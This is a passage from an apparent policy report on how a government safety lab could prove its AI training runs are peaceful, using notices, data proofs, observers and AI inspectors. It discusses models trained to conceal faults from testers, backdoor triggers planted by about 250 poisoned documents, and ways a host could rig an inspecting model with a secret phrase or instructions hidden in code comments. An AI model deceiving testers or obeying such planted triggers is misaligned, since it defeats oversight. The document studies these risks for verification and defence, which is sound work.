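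Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the host's permission, but they have to protect their sources, which makes it hard to convince anyone else of what they find. The host could make their work easier without giving up much. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" that the other used for verification. A government with a safety lab could likewise promise not to disguise large data centres or build them underground. Concealing one would then break the promise, so a rival that found it would not have to prove what it was for.

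The same government could also rent or requisition commercial chips, which pose a different problem because their data centres are not secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would confirm the notification before providing the computing power. If the government shared those notices with its rival, the rival could compare the lab with the rest of the country's AI industry. Developers could avoid the system by renting computers in countries that had not joined it.

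Even complete records of what companies had done would not show what they might do under government orders. The host could pass a law against using commercial computers to get round the lab's cap, and the cloud companies could let outsiders confirm that no lab project was running on their machines. But a later government could repeal the law.

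## Publishing what each training run is for

Inspectors could confirm every number behind a lab's cap and still not know why the lab had trained its models. A government can try to show this by publishing a notice of each training run's purpose. It could start at once, because notices require no new equipment or agreement with another state. But a government can easily write a false notice, and outsiders can check only parts of it.

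### What a notice would contain

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight things an AI company could disclose before a frontier training run: the dates, the planned FLOP, a description of the data, the expected capabilities and risks, the plan for monitoring the model during training, the location and size of the computing cluster, the security measures, and the teams that will test the model. Belfield argues that disclosure would add little work because companies already need all this information to plan a run.

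He was writing about companies, whose main purpose is usually to sell a product. A state lab would also have to explain the research question, the capabilities it wants the model to learn or avoid, who may use the model, and what will happen to the weights.

The table shows a notice for an invented run on 10,000 of the chips used in earlier examples.

| Item | Entry in the notice | Could an outsider check it? |
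|---|---|---|
| Research question | If a model has learned to hide a fault from its testers, does ordinary safety training remove the fault? | No |
| Dates | 1 to 18 March 2027 | Yes, with power readings from the site |
| Chips | 10,000 at the declared site | Yes, by counting them |
| Size | 100 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Mostly, from the chips and the running time |
| Data | Public web text and code, plus 20,000 examples written to plant the fault; no biological sequences | Partly, by sampling the data and repeating parts of the run |
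| Capability to train | Concealing one kind of coding error | Partly, by testing the model |
| Capability to avoid | Breaking into computer systems without human help | Partly; tests can reveal an ability but can't prove that it is absent |
| Tests | Eight weeks, by lab staff and an outside institute | Yes, by asking the institute |
| Users | 40 named researchers, none from the armed forces or intelligence services | Partly, from access records |
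| Funding | Civilian science budget | Partly, from public accounts |
| Weights | No copies outside the site; deletion by 30 September 2027 | Partly; a witness can watch the lab delete one copy but can't rule out others |

A rival can also check some of these entries against one another. Belfield points out that the length of a run, its FLOP, the amount of data and the expected capability should be consistent. Suppose the lab had announced the same model and data but a run of 60 days. At 40% utilisation, its chips could do about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, three and a half times what the model needs. A rival would want to know what the extra compute was for. However, a government trying to deceive its rival could do the same arithmetic and publish consistent numbers.

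The lab should publish the notice before the run starts, so that it can't change the stated purpose after seeing the results. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason. During the run, the lab would publish an update if it used much more computing power than planned, changed the data or found a dangerous ability it had not expected. Belfield notes that such surprises happen even when developers plan carefully. A final notice would give the actual FLOP used, the test results and the location of every copy of the weights, and would explain any difference from the plan.

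A lab that makes a hundred medium-sized runs a year could publish one notice for each series of runs that address the same question, rather than one for each run. The notice would have to give the number of runs in the series and their combined size.

### Why outsiders can't check a purpose

Intentions leave no physical trace, and the people who approve a run may have different ones. The researchers may want to study deception, while a minister funds the work because it might help the intelligence services. Intentions also change, and no measurement made at the time of the notice can rule out a later government using the weights for another purpose.

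A rival learns more from promises that an observation could contradict. Nobody can disprove a statement that the lab wants "to understand deception". But if the government promises to delete the model's weights by 30 September and researchers are still using them in October, it has broken its word, whatever it originally intended.

A rival can also look for indirect evidence of a training run's purpose, probably best found in the tasks the lab uses in later training, because the general text used in the first stage is much the same in every project. To measure whether a model can hack, a lab usually only has to give it hacking problems and mark the answers. If the lab also repeatedly rewards the model for solving them, the model gets better at hacking. A rival that finds such training can ask the lab to explain it, but the training doesn't prove a military purpose, because safety researchers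 sometimes train a model on a dangerous task to find the upper limit of its ability.

Staffing and funding are easier to see, but also easier to disguise. A lab funded by a science ministry and staffed mostly by people who study models' inner workings looks different from one whose staff come from a cyber command. But governments can move money between budgets and lend military staff to a civilian lab without changing their job titles. A defence ministry might also fund real safety research, so military funding is weak evidence that a lab's safety work is a cover.

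Military access to the model is closer to what a rival fears. The government could bar the armed forces from using the lab's models and let an auditor read the access records. But the records might not show it if someone carried a copy of the model out of the building. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A publication record is harder to fake because it takes years to build, and a cover lab would need real safety researchers doing work that other specialists found useful. Such a record is good evidence that the lab does safety research, but it does little to show that the lab does nothing else. As in the earlier Bayes example, evidence should reassure rivals only to the extent that a deceptive government would be less likely than an honest one to provide it.

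### Proofs of training data

Because the data are such useful evidence, researchers have looked for ways to prove what a lab trained on. The lab first commits itself to a set of documents. It calculates a hash of each document, the kind of short fingerprint described in the previous section. It then hashes these hashes in pairs and repeats this until only one hash is left, which it publishes with the notice. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree. If the lab later altered a single document, the final hash would no longer match. The lab could also prove that a particular document belonged to the set without revealing the others. It would reveal only that document and the hashes that connect it to the published hash, about 30 for a set of a billion documents.

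This fixes the contents of the set but does not show that the lab used them. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a "proof of training data", which combines the repeated computation already described with a statistical test that needs less computation. The test works because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. The inspector takes the documents listed for one stage of the run and measures how well the model predicts them immediately before and after that stage. If the lab used them, the model's error should fall more on these documents than on similar ones it has not reached yet. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of false records, including those produced by every type of attack known from earlier research.

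It is harder to show that the lab used nothing else, and even a small addition can matter a great deal. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion weights. If a lab hid 250 such documents among a billion, inspectors who read documents at random would need to read about 12 million for a 95% chance of finding one. Repeating random parts of the run has the same weakness. If the lab added the documents in only one of 10,000 intervals, inspectors who repeated 300 intervals would have a 3% chance of catching it. A program could scan the entire set, but it would find only the kinds of material it was written to detect.

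These methods also require the lab to let someone handle its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, could in principle avoid this. The lab could prove that it had trained the declared model on the committed data while keeping both secret. But producing such a proof still takes far too long. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. The model in the example notice has 10,000 times as many weights and would need a very large number of steps.

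Even a perfect proof would cover only the declared run, not later training of the copied weights at another site. An inspector who knows every document in the training set still has to judge whether the run is meant for defence or attack.

### The annual returns on biological research

Biologists have faced this problem for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a country may keep a dangerous microbe therefore depends on what it wants the microbe for. The convention has no inspectors, but in 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

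One of the forms they fill in, part 2 of Form A, covers national research on defence against biological weapons and is the closest existing model for a safety lab's notices. A government states whether it has such a programme and, if so, describes its objectives, funding, main activities and contracted work. For each important facility, it reports the location, the floor area of laboratories at each containment level, the numbers of military and civilian staff, their scientific disciplines and the sources of funding. It also describes the publication policy, lists recent papers and names the types of microbes and toxins in use. A rival would want nearly the same indirect evidence about an AI lab. Other forms cover subjects such as unusual outbreaks of disease, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

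Few governments took part in the early years, but participation has grown. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report on a meeting of the convention's members in Geneva, counts 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The convention has 189 members, so about 40% sent nothing even in the better year. According to the United Nations' transcript, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the small office that collects the returns had received 102 by mid-August 2025, 14 more than at the same point in 2024. The number of members that had never sent a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. The office credits training courses for much of this improvement, but voluntary contributions fund the courses, and the office warned that the progress could reverse if the money stopped.

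More returns do not necessarily mean better ones. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues describe doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and a lack of analysis. Some of the faults are unintentional. Officials told the office that they often lacked the legal power to demand information from other ministries, or enough time before the April deadline. Governments also interpret some questions differently.

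Few officials regularly read other countries' returns. At a workshop in 2024, the office polled about 60 of the officials responsible for their own countries' returns. Only 7% said they regularly looked at those of other countries, while 30% hardly ever did and 29% never did. The public can't read most returns, because about 65% of those in 2025 were open only to other governments. The official website, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*, makes a return public only if the government that wrote it agrees.

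A worried rival would probably read a single safety lab's notices more closely than small countries read one another's forms. The lab would publish few notices, and the rival would have intelligence analysts to read them. Small countries with no reason to suspect their neighbours have much less motive to study what they file.

The exchange has no procedure for settling one government's doubts about another's return. Daniel Feakes, who heads the office (CBW Events, 2025), told the meeting that the forms were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed to assess whether a country was obeying the convention. His staff distribute and count the returns. Switzerland wanted the office to report on their content as well. Iran objected to any use of open sources in such a report, and excluding them would have made it harder to compare the returns with other evidence.

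A government with doubts can still use the convention to raise the matter privately, call a consultative meeting of all members or complain to the UN Security Council. In 2022 Russia called a meeting and then complained to the Security Council, accusing the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it. The meeting ended without agreement, and only China joined Russia in voting for a Security Council investigation.

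A country's return may reveal little about its purpose. Russia told the 2025 meeting that it had taken part every year since the exchange began in 1987. In the first of those years, the Soviet Union was running the largest secret biological weapons programme in history, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Moscow could file returns while keeping the programme, so filing them was no evidence of innocence.

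The American case is closer to a safety lab's situation. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that US agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment. The government said it wanted to understand the threat, much as a safety lab might train a deceptive model to understand deception. But it had not mentioned the projects in its annual returns. If the purpose was defensive, as the government maintained, the omission made the work look worse than declaring it would have. A safety lab will be tempted to leave out the runs that would most alarm a rival, but a rival will be least forgiving if it discovers that those runs were hidden.

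The forms are also out of date. Governments last made major changes to them in 1991 and small ones in 2011. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Russia was still pressing in August 2026 for a new form covering military biological work that countries do abroad, and the members' working group had only one more session, in December, before a review conference in 2027. The group's mandate, which appears in a paper from UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, treats transparency and verification as separate subjects. It also allows the group to consider legally binding measures. A government could avoid some of these problems by promising from the start to report its lab's training runs wherever they take place, including on rented computers abroad, and by setting a date for revising the form.

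Clear wording also helps. At the August session, delegates found that earlier conferences had asked members to report on international cooperation "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. The wording was unambiguous in the other five official languages. In AI, "training run", "new model" and "deletion" could cause similar arguments.

### Advance notice of missile launches

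Notices have worked better where the other side can see the event for itself. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile's payload should come down. The notices are meant to prevent either government from mistaking a test for an attack.

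Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, so the other side knows if a missile takes off without notice or heads somewhere unexpected. The missile's path also soon gives a good indication of its purpose. With a training run, a rival might see power use at the declared site rise on the promised day, but that would not show what the model was for.

A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin before the rocket came down in the sea. A government that publishes training notices should therefore agree with its rival on which office will receive them and who will pass them on to the analysts watching the lab.

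### What to keep back

The main objections to publishing are that it could help competitors, spread dangerous knowledge or create suspicion about whatever the government leaves out.

Companies worry most about commercial secrets. Belfield notes that competitors can learn about a company's costs and when it will release its next model from the dates and size of a run, and that companies are especially protective of their data. A state lab has no product to launch, so it can publish the dates of its runs more freely. But it may use data or methods that a company has supplied in confidence, and would then need the company's permission to describe them.

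A saboteur could also use exact dates to time an attack. Belfield wants governments to know the dates partly so that they can defend the run, but a rival would receive them too. The lab could announce only the month and give the precise dates afterwards. It would gain little by hiding the location, which a rival with satellites probably knows already.

Hazardous findings are a harder problem for a safety lab than for most companies. If the lab announced that training on a particular kind of data had made a model able to design a dangerous virus, it would be telling others how to make such a model. Even the research question could give them a hint. The lab might instead publish a notice saying that the run concerns biological risk, with its size and the rules for handling the weights, and leave out the method.

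Belfield's solution is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and trusted bodies get the details. For example, a company could state publicly that its security is adequate and tell its own government exactly what the measures are. A rival state is not a trusted body, so the approach needs some adjustment. A safety lab could publish the size, general purpose and rules of each run, and give the rival government more detail about the tests and data under a confidentiality agreement. It would withhold the hazardous methods and the security arrangements from both the public and the rival.

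The rival's analysts need the technical detail, and the public summary lets people at home hold the government to its promises. The biological returns that only governments can read create little of that public pressure.

The lab can also prove later that it did not rewrite a secret notice. Before the run, it adds a long random number to the text, calculates a hash of both, and publishes the hash. The random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. Years later, when the information is no longer dangerous, the lab can release the notice and the number so that anyone can check them against the hash. This check cannot show whether the original notice was true.

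Withheld information will cause suspicion, but the government can limit that suspicion. The lab could number its runs in order and publish an entry for every one, even if some entries state only that the details are secret and give a general reason. It should also report how much of its computing power went into the secret runs. Rivals would rightly care more about this than about the number of secret runs, because a few runs can use most of the computing power. For example, if a lab publishes full notices for 37 of its 40 runs in a year, but the other three used 3 × 10²⁵ of the year's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it has explained only 40% of its computing.

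Tiered disclosure can't help if the two governments disagree about what is dangerous to reveal, and a government can always claim that an embarrassing run is too dangerous to disclose. The rival can't test that claim without seeing the information. Letting outsiders inspect the secret entries under strict rules would help, but that goes beyond publishing notices.

### Disclosure or red lines

Chinese writers have shown some interest in disclosure, though mostly by American companies. In a September 2026 article, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a government-linked think tank in Beijing, doubted the value of fixed red lines for AI and asked US companies to disclose risks. Such doubt has a good technical basis if the line is a number of FLOP, since better methods change what a run of that size can produce. Disclosure requires less prior agreement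 about what is dangerous, and the companies know things about their models that a foreign government can't easily find out.

Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, offers a different view from Liu's. Li wrote after the Washington summit that the two countries could set up a system for risk warnings and incident reports and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. Li's article, *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither country will pause alone because each fears losing its position. Red lines are compatible with disclosure, and a red line on behaviour, such as letting a model break into foreign networks, would take longer to go out of date than one on computing power. But a government would still need information about the other side's models to know whether that side was close to crossing it.

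Some American analysts would also start by sharing information. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regularly exchanging plans and research on assessing models' risks, without requiring either side to trade concessions. Red lines might come later, once the exchange had restored a minimum of trust. A safety lab's notices would fit easily into such an exchange, because a government can describe its own research without first making companies reveal theirs.

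Notices from a government lab would meet only part of the Chinese demand, however, because they would not cover American AI companies. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any "substantive" talks.

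Beijing would also have to protect the confidential part of any training notice it received. Paul Triolo told VOA that the planned US-China channel for AI incidents would last only if the two governments protected sensitive information, and the same is true of these notices. If Chinese officials passed details of an American run to a Chinese company, or quoted them in public to embarrass Washington, the United States would probably disclose much less in the next notice.

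## Foreign observers in the laboratory

A government that keeps some of its training notices secret could still show them to a few foreign observers, along with the machines and people they describe. Observers can verify things that no published form can prove. They may also learn more than the host intended, so the value of an offer of access depends on its terms.

### Four ways to let observers in

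The simplest arrangement is a guided visit once or twice a year. Under inspection on request, a rival asks the host a question and sends people to find the answer. Resident observers work at the lab for months at a time. A neutral body, such as an international agency, could also send its own inspectors and report to both governments. The table lists terms that a government might offer for each arrangement.

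| Arrangement | What observers may see | What they may report | Who can refuse entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided visit | Rooms on a planned route, selected test results, staff the host has picked; no logs or code | Anything they saw | The host, at any time |
| Inspection on request | Rooms, logs and test results that bear on the question; code only through agreed searches; staff the inspectors pick | An answer to the question and a list of what the host withheld | The host can limit access but not refuse the visit |
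| Resident observers | Most working rooms, current logs, test results and staff, every day; some code, on the host's computers | Regular reports, after the host has removed agreed kinds of secret | The host approves each person and can send them home |
| Neutral body | Any of the above, as the agreement provides | Conclusions to both governments; the evidence stays with the body | The host can reject individual inspectors but not the body |

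A host that chooses the date of a guided visit can pick a day when no forbidden work is running. Surprise visits work better, but only if they are frequent. Suppose a lab hides one forbidden run lasting 20 days in a year. Four visits on random days have about a 20% chance of coinciding with it, twelve have a 49% chance, and 52 have a 95% chance. Even visitors who arrive during the run will see only racks of busy machines. If they can read logs that the host cannot alter, they can find the run months after it ended, so the timing of their visit matters much less.

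The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The other member can't refuse, although the convention's executive council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. By 2025 no member had demanded one. A demand amounts to a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. A rival would be more likely to use inspections if it had a yearly quota of them and didn't have to give a reason.

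Resident observers notice changes, such as a newly locked corridor or a team moving to another building. They don't necessarily need access to the whole site. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and their Soviet and later Russian counterparts lived beside one in Utah. They checked large vehicles leaving through the gate and stayed away from the production lines. At an AI lab, residents at the door of the data hall could record every chip and storage drive that went in or out.

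A host can accept observers from a neutral body more easily than the rival's own officials. But the rival then has to trust those observers, and the host can influence who they are. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. It had the legal right to reject individual inspectors, so it could do this without expelling the agency.

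### Managed access, step by step

Managed access is inspection under agreed rules that let the host hide sensitive items while still answering the inspector's question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can cover equipment, lock away papers, log off computers and let inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of entering them all. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the question another way. Nuclear inspectors have worked on similar terms in uranium enrichment plants since the 1980s. They can enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice to check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium, but they don't look inside the centrifuges.

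In the hypothetical training run from the previous section, a lab uses 10,000 chips to train a model that hides a coding error from its testers. The lab claims it did not also train the model to break into computer systems, and a rival wants to check.

The two sides would begin by writing down the claim and the evidence that would contradict it. Apollo Research tests AI models for signs of covertly working against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that outside evaluators at AI companies try to verify or falsify specific claims. A vague claim, such as "the lab works on safety", would give observers a reason to ask to see everything.

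The host would then list what it intends to hide, and the two sides would agree on a substitute for each item. A signed statement is the weakest substitute but sometimes the only one. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, it asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR's assessment would depend on. A host could lie on such a checklist, but the lie would be specific, so any employee who knew the truth could expose it.

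The observers would hand over their phones on arrival and use the host's computers. This protects the host from hidden recorders but requires the observers to trust its equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Open Skies Treaty dealt with the same problem. The country under observation could inspect the foreign aircraft before its flight or provide an aircraft itself, and both sides had agreed in advance on the sensors. At a lab, the host could offer ten identical laptops. The observers would pick one to work on and take others home to dismantle.

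The observers would next read the scheduling log, which records when each job started and ended and how many chips it used. The host could replace project names with code numbers. The observers would compare the log with the site's power readings and the published notice, and ask about any large job that appeared in only one of them.

To check what the model learned, foreign observers need evidence from the tasks used in its later training. The host could keep these tasks on its own computer and use a program whose code both sides had read to search them for hacking exercises. The observers would see only the number of matches. They could test the program by adding a few hacking exercises of their own and checking whether it found them.

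The observers could also test the finished model without seeing its weights. They would bring problems on a sealed drive and load them onto a computer that both sides had examined. The computer would calculate a hash of the weights, which should match the one the lab published at the end of the run. It would then give the model the problems and print a score. A high score would be good evidence against the lab's claim, but a low score would be weaker evidence for it, especially as this lab has trained its model to hide things from testers.

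Private interviews with staff might fill some of the gaps. The observers would choose whom to interview, and the host could tell staff beforehand which subjects to avoid. Before the observers left, the host would review their notes and remove only the kinds of information on the agreed list. The observers could still report that the host had removed something and how much this weakened their conclusion.

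By the end, the observers would have a fair idea of the size of the run and reasonable evidence that the lab had not openly trained the model to hack. They would not have seen the weights or the training code. Their confidence would depend heavily on the search program, which would find only what its developers thought to look for.

### AI systems as inspectors

An AI model could read a lab's code and data much more flexibly than a simple search program. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want rival states to inspect each other's AI projects, suggest having AI systems examine the code and return a single bit (yes or no) on whether the project complies. The rival would see only that answer, even though the inspecting system would have full access.

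The two governments would agree on the question and the inspecting model, then record a hash of both so that neither side could change them. They would load the model onto computers in a sealed room with no outside connection. The host would load its code, data and logs, and the observers would check these files against the hashes the lab had published. After the model answered, the host would destroy the drives.

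Restricting the answer to one bit protects the weights almost completely. Copying the 200-gigabyte model in the earlier example would take 1.6 trillion yes-or-no answers. Short secrets are less safe, because twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, which might be enough to learn an important setting in the lab's training method. The two sides would therefore have to limit the number of questions and agree on them in advance. They should also release every answer after the same delay, since the time the system takes to answer could also reveal information.

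The rival has to be able to trust a "yes" from the inspecting model. A host that built the model could have trained it to approve any code that contained a secret phrase. The earlier finding that about 250 documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger suggests this wouldn't be difficult. Even if someone else had built the model, the host could try hiding instructions to it in the comments of the code being inspected.

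The host has to be able to trust a "no" from the inspector, because a rival that built the inspector could rig it to fail an innocent lab and use the result as an excuse for sabotage. The host also has to be sure that no information except the answer leaves the room.

Letting both sides study the inspecting model would help, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden trigger. Testing it on cases with known violations would measure its ordinary mistakes but could miss a trigger that neither side happened to set off. Each government could instead build its own inspector and run both. Two "yes" results would be convincing, but either government could create a dispute at any time by making its own system return "no".

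Honest mistakes would also be common. If an inspector wrongly failed 2% of harmless runs and reviewed 100 of them in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. People should therefore examine a failed run more closely before anyone makes an accusation.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods may be one of the safer research subjects for rivals to work on together. They also warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure. That risk is particularly serious for an inspector, which is useful only if both sides believe it.

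### The open laboratories offer

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences, some of them based in space, against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that such defences would let the United States strike first without suffering much retaliation. At the Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan tried to reassure them by offering to let Soviet experts visit American research sites and see that the programme did not involve offensive weapons. He wanted American experts to visit comparable Soviet sites in return.

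In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to open Soviet laboratories, but only to verify a ban on space weapons, and Reagan did not want a ban. The offer therefore settled nothing. Even if every Soviet visitor to American laboratories had been convinced that the research was defensive, the finished system would have worried Moscow just as much.

The visits took place four years later, when relations were much better. In July 1989, American scientists and members of Congress went to Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan where the Pentagon had suspected the Soviet Union of developing lasers to attack satellites. They found lasers far too weak to do that. That December, Soviet experts visited two American missile-defence projects, a chemical laser in California and a particle-beam experiment at Los Alamos.

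The Sary Shagan visit succeeded because it addressed a question that scientists could answer by looking at equipment. A powerful laser needs a large power supply and heavy optics, and the visitors could see that these were missing. A visitor to a safety lab can judge the number of chips in roughly the same way, but not the purpose of the work. The visits also owed a lot to improving relations. In September 1989, before the Soviet experts reached California, Moscow dropped its demand that a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons depend on an agreement about missile defence.

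### Russian officers at missile-defence sites

In 2007 the United States planned to put ten missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. It said they were a defence against Iran, but Russia suspected they were meant to weaken its nuclear deterrent. In October, Robert Gates and Condoleezza Rice, the US secretaries of defence and state, went to Moscow with proposals that included a Russian presence at the sites. They also suggested leaving the system switched off until Iran had missiles that could reach Europe.

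Russian officials showed some interest but complained that the written version of the US offer, which arrived in November, offered less than they had heard in person. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, wanted Russian officers at the sites permanently, with instruments showing where the radar was pointing. The last Soviet troops had left Poland and the Czech Republic only in the early 1990s, and neither country wanted Russian officers based there again. The United States had made its offer subject to their consent, so it couldn't deliver what Moscow asked for. President Obama cancelled the plan in September 2009, before the sites were built.

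Permanent observers could have told Moscow where the radar was pointed that day, but not whether a later president would add more interceptors. Observers at a safety lab could likewise check the chips it has now, but not how many it will add later. The Polish and Czech objections also show why a government should get the agreement of everyone who controls the premises before it invites a rival. At a safety lab, that might include a company that owns the data centre or an ally that has lent it staff.

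### Visits to biological facilities

British and American experts first inspected Soviet biological laboratories in January 1991, while the Soviet Union was still hiding its weapons programme. That December, Soviet experts paid a return visit to American sites. They included Ken Alibek, a senior official in the secret programme. He later wrote that he saw no sign of an American offensive programme, but that his superiors still wanted a report saying there was one.

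After President Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement in September 1992. It allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, staff interviews, and audio and video recording. Visitors had to respect commercial secrets. The three governments were to work out terms for visits to military sites later.

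British and American teams visited Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. The Russians then visited sites in the West, including Pfizer plants in the United States and the vaccine maker Evans Medical in Britain. One Pfizer site had been an American biological weapons factory during the Second World War, and the Russian team treated it with suspicion. The three governments never agreed on how to visit military laboratories, which worried the British and Americans most, and the process petered out in the mid-1990s.

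Russia's insistence on strict reciprocity was part of the trouble. Western governments thought they were clearing up the remains of an illegal Soviet programme, while Moscow wanted both sides treated as equally suspect. Companies with nothing to do with the dispute therefore had to admit foreign inspectors. The access terms for civilian sites were about as generous as any government has offered, but they were of little use once the serious questions concerned buildings the terms didn't cover. Similarly, a rival allowed into every room of a civilian safety lab could still worry about a defence ministry's data centre nearby.

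### Subcritical nuclear experiments

In a subcritical experiment, scientists use ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The United States, Russia and China say they no longer test nuclear weapons, but outsiders can't easily tell a subcritical experiment from a very small nuclear test, since both take place in sealed chambers, often underground. The United States has accused Russia of conducting such small tests and raised concerns about China.

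In June 2023, Jill Hruby, who then ran the US nuclear weapons complex, told a conference in Vienna that her country was open to mutual observation. Each side would bring radiation detectors to the other's subcritical experiments and confirm that no chain reaction had taken place. Neither Russia nor China publicly accepted, and that November Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests.

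The idea was technically attractive because a radiation detector outside the chamber can settle a narrow question without revealing much of the experiment's design. But Russia had invaded Ukraine the year before and had stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces, so it had little interest in a new kind of access. The proposal also required the three countries to develop the equipment and rules together, which gave each of them many chances to refuse. A safety lab has no comparable measurement, except perhaps the amount of computing power it uses.

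### Embedded evaluators in 2026

AI companies began their own experiment with resident observers in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed his company, Anthropic, to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and urged competitors to do the same. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how a company trained its models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside large banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon made a similar promise.

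Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator, and conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The choice also raised doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, while a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they had other significant business with.

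Publication was the hardest subject to settle. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors.

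On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are unusually generous, and only METR had them in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's permission to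 publish.

OpenAI offered less in November, when it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its pilot. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' written reasoning and selected safety tests. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and says its access is not "employee-like".

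Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He also quotes Apollo's rule that it can publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo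 can report the refusal.

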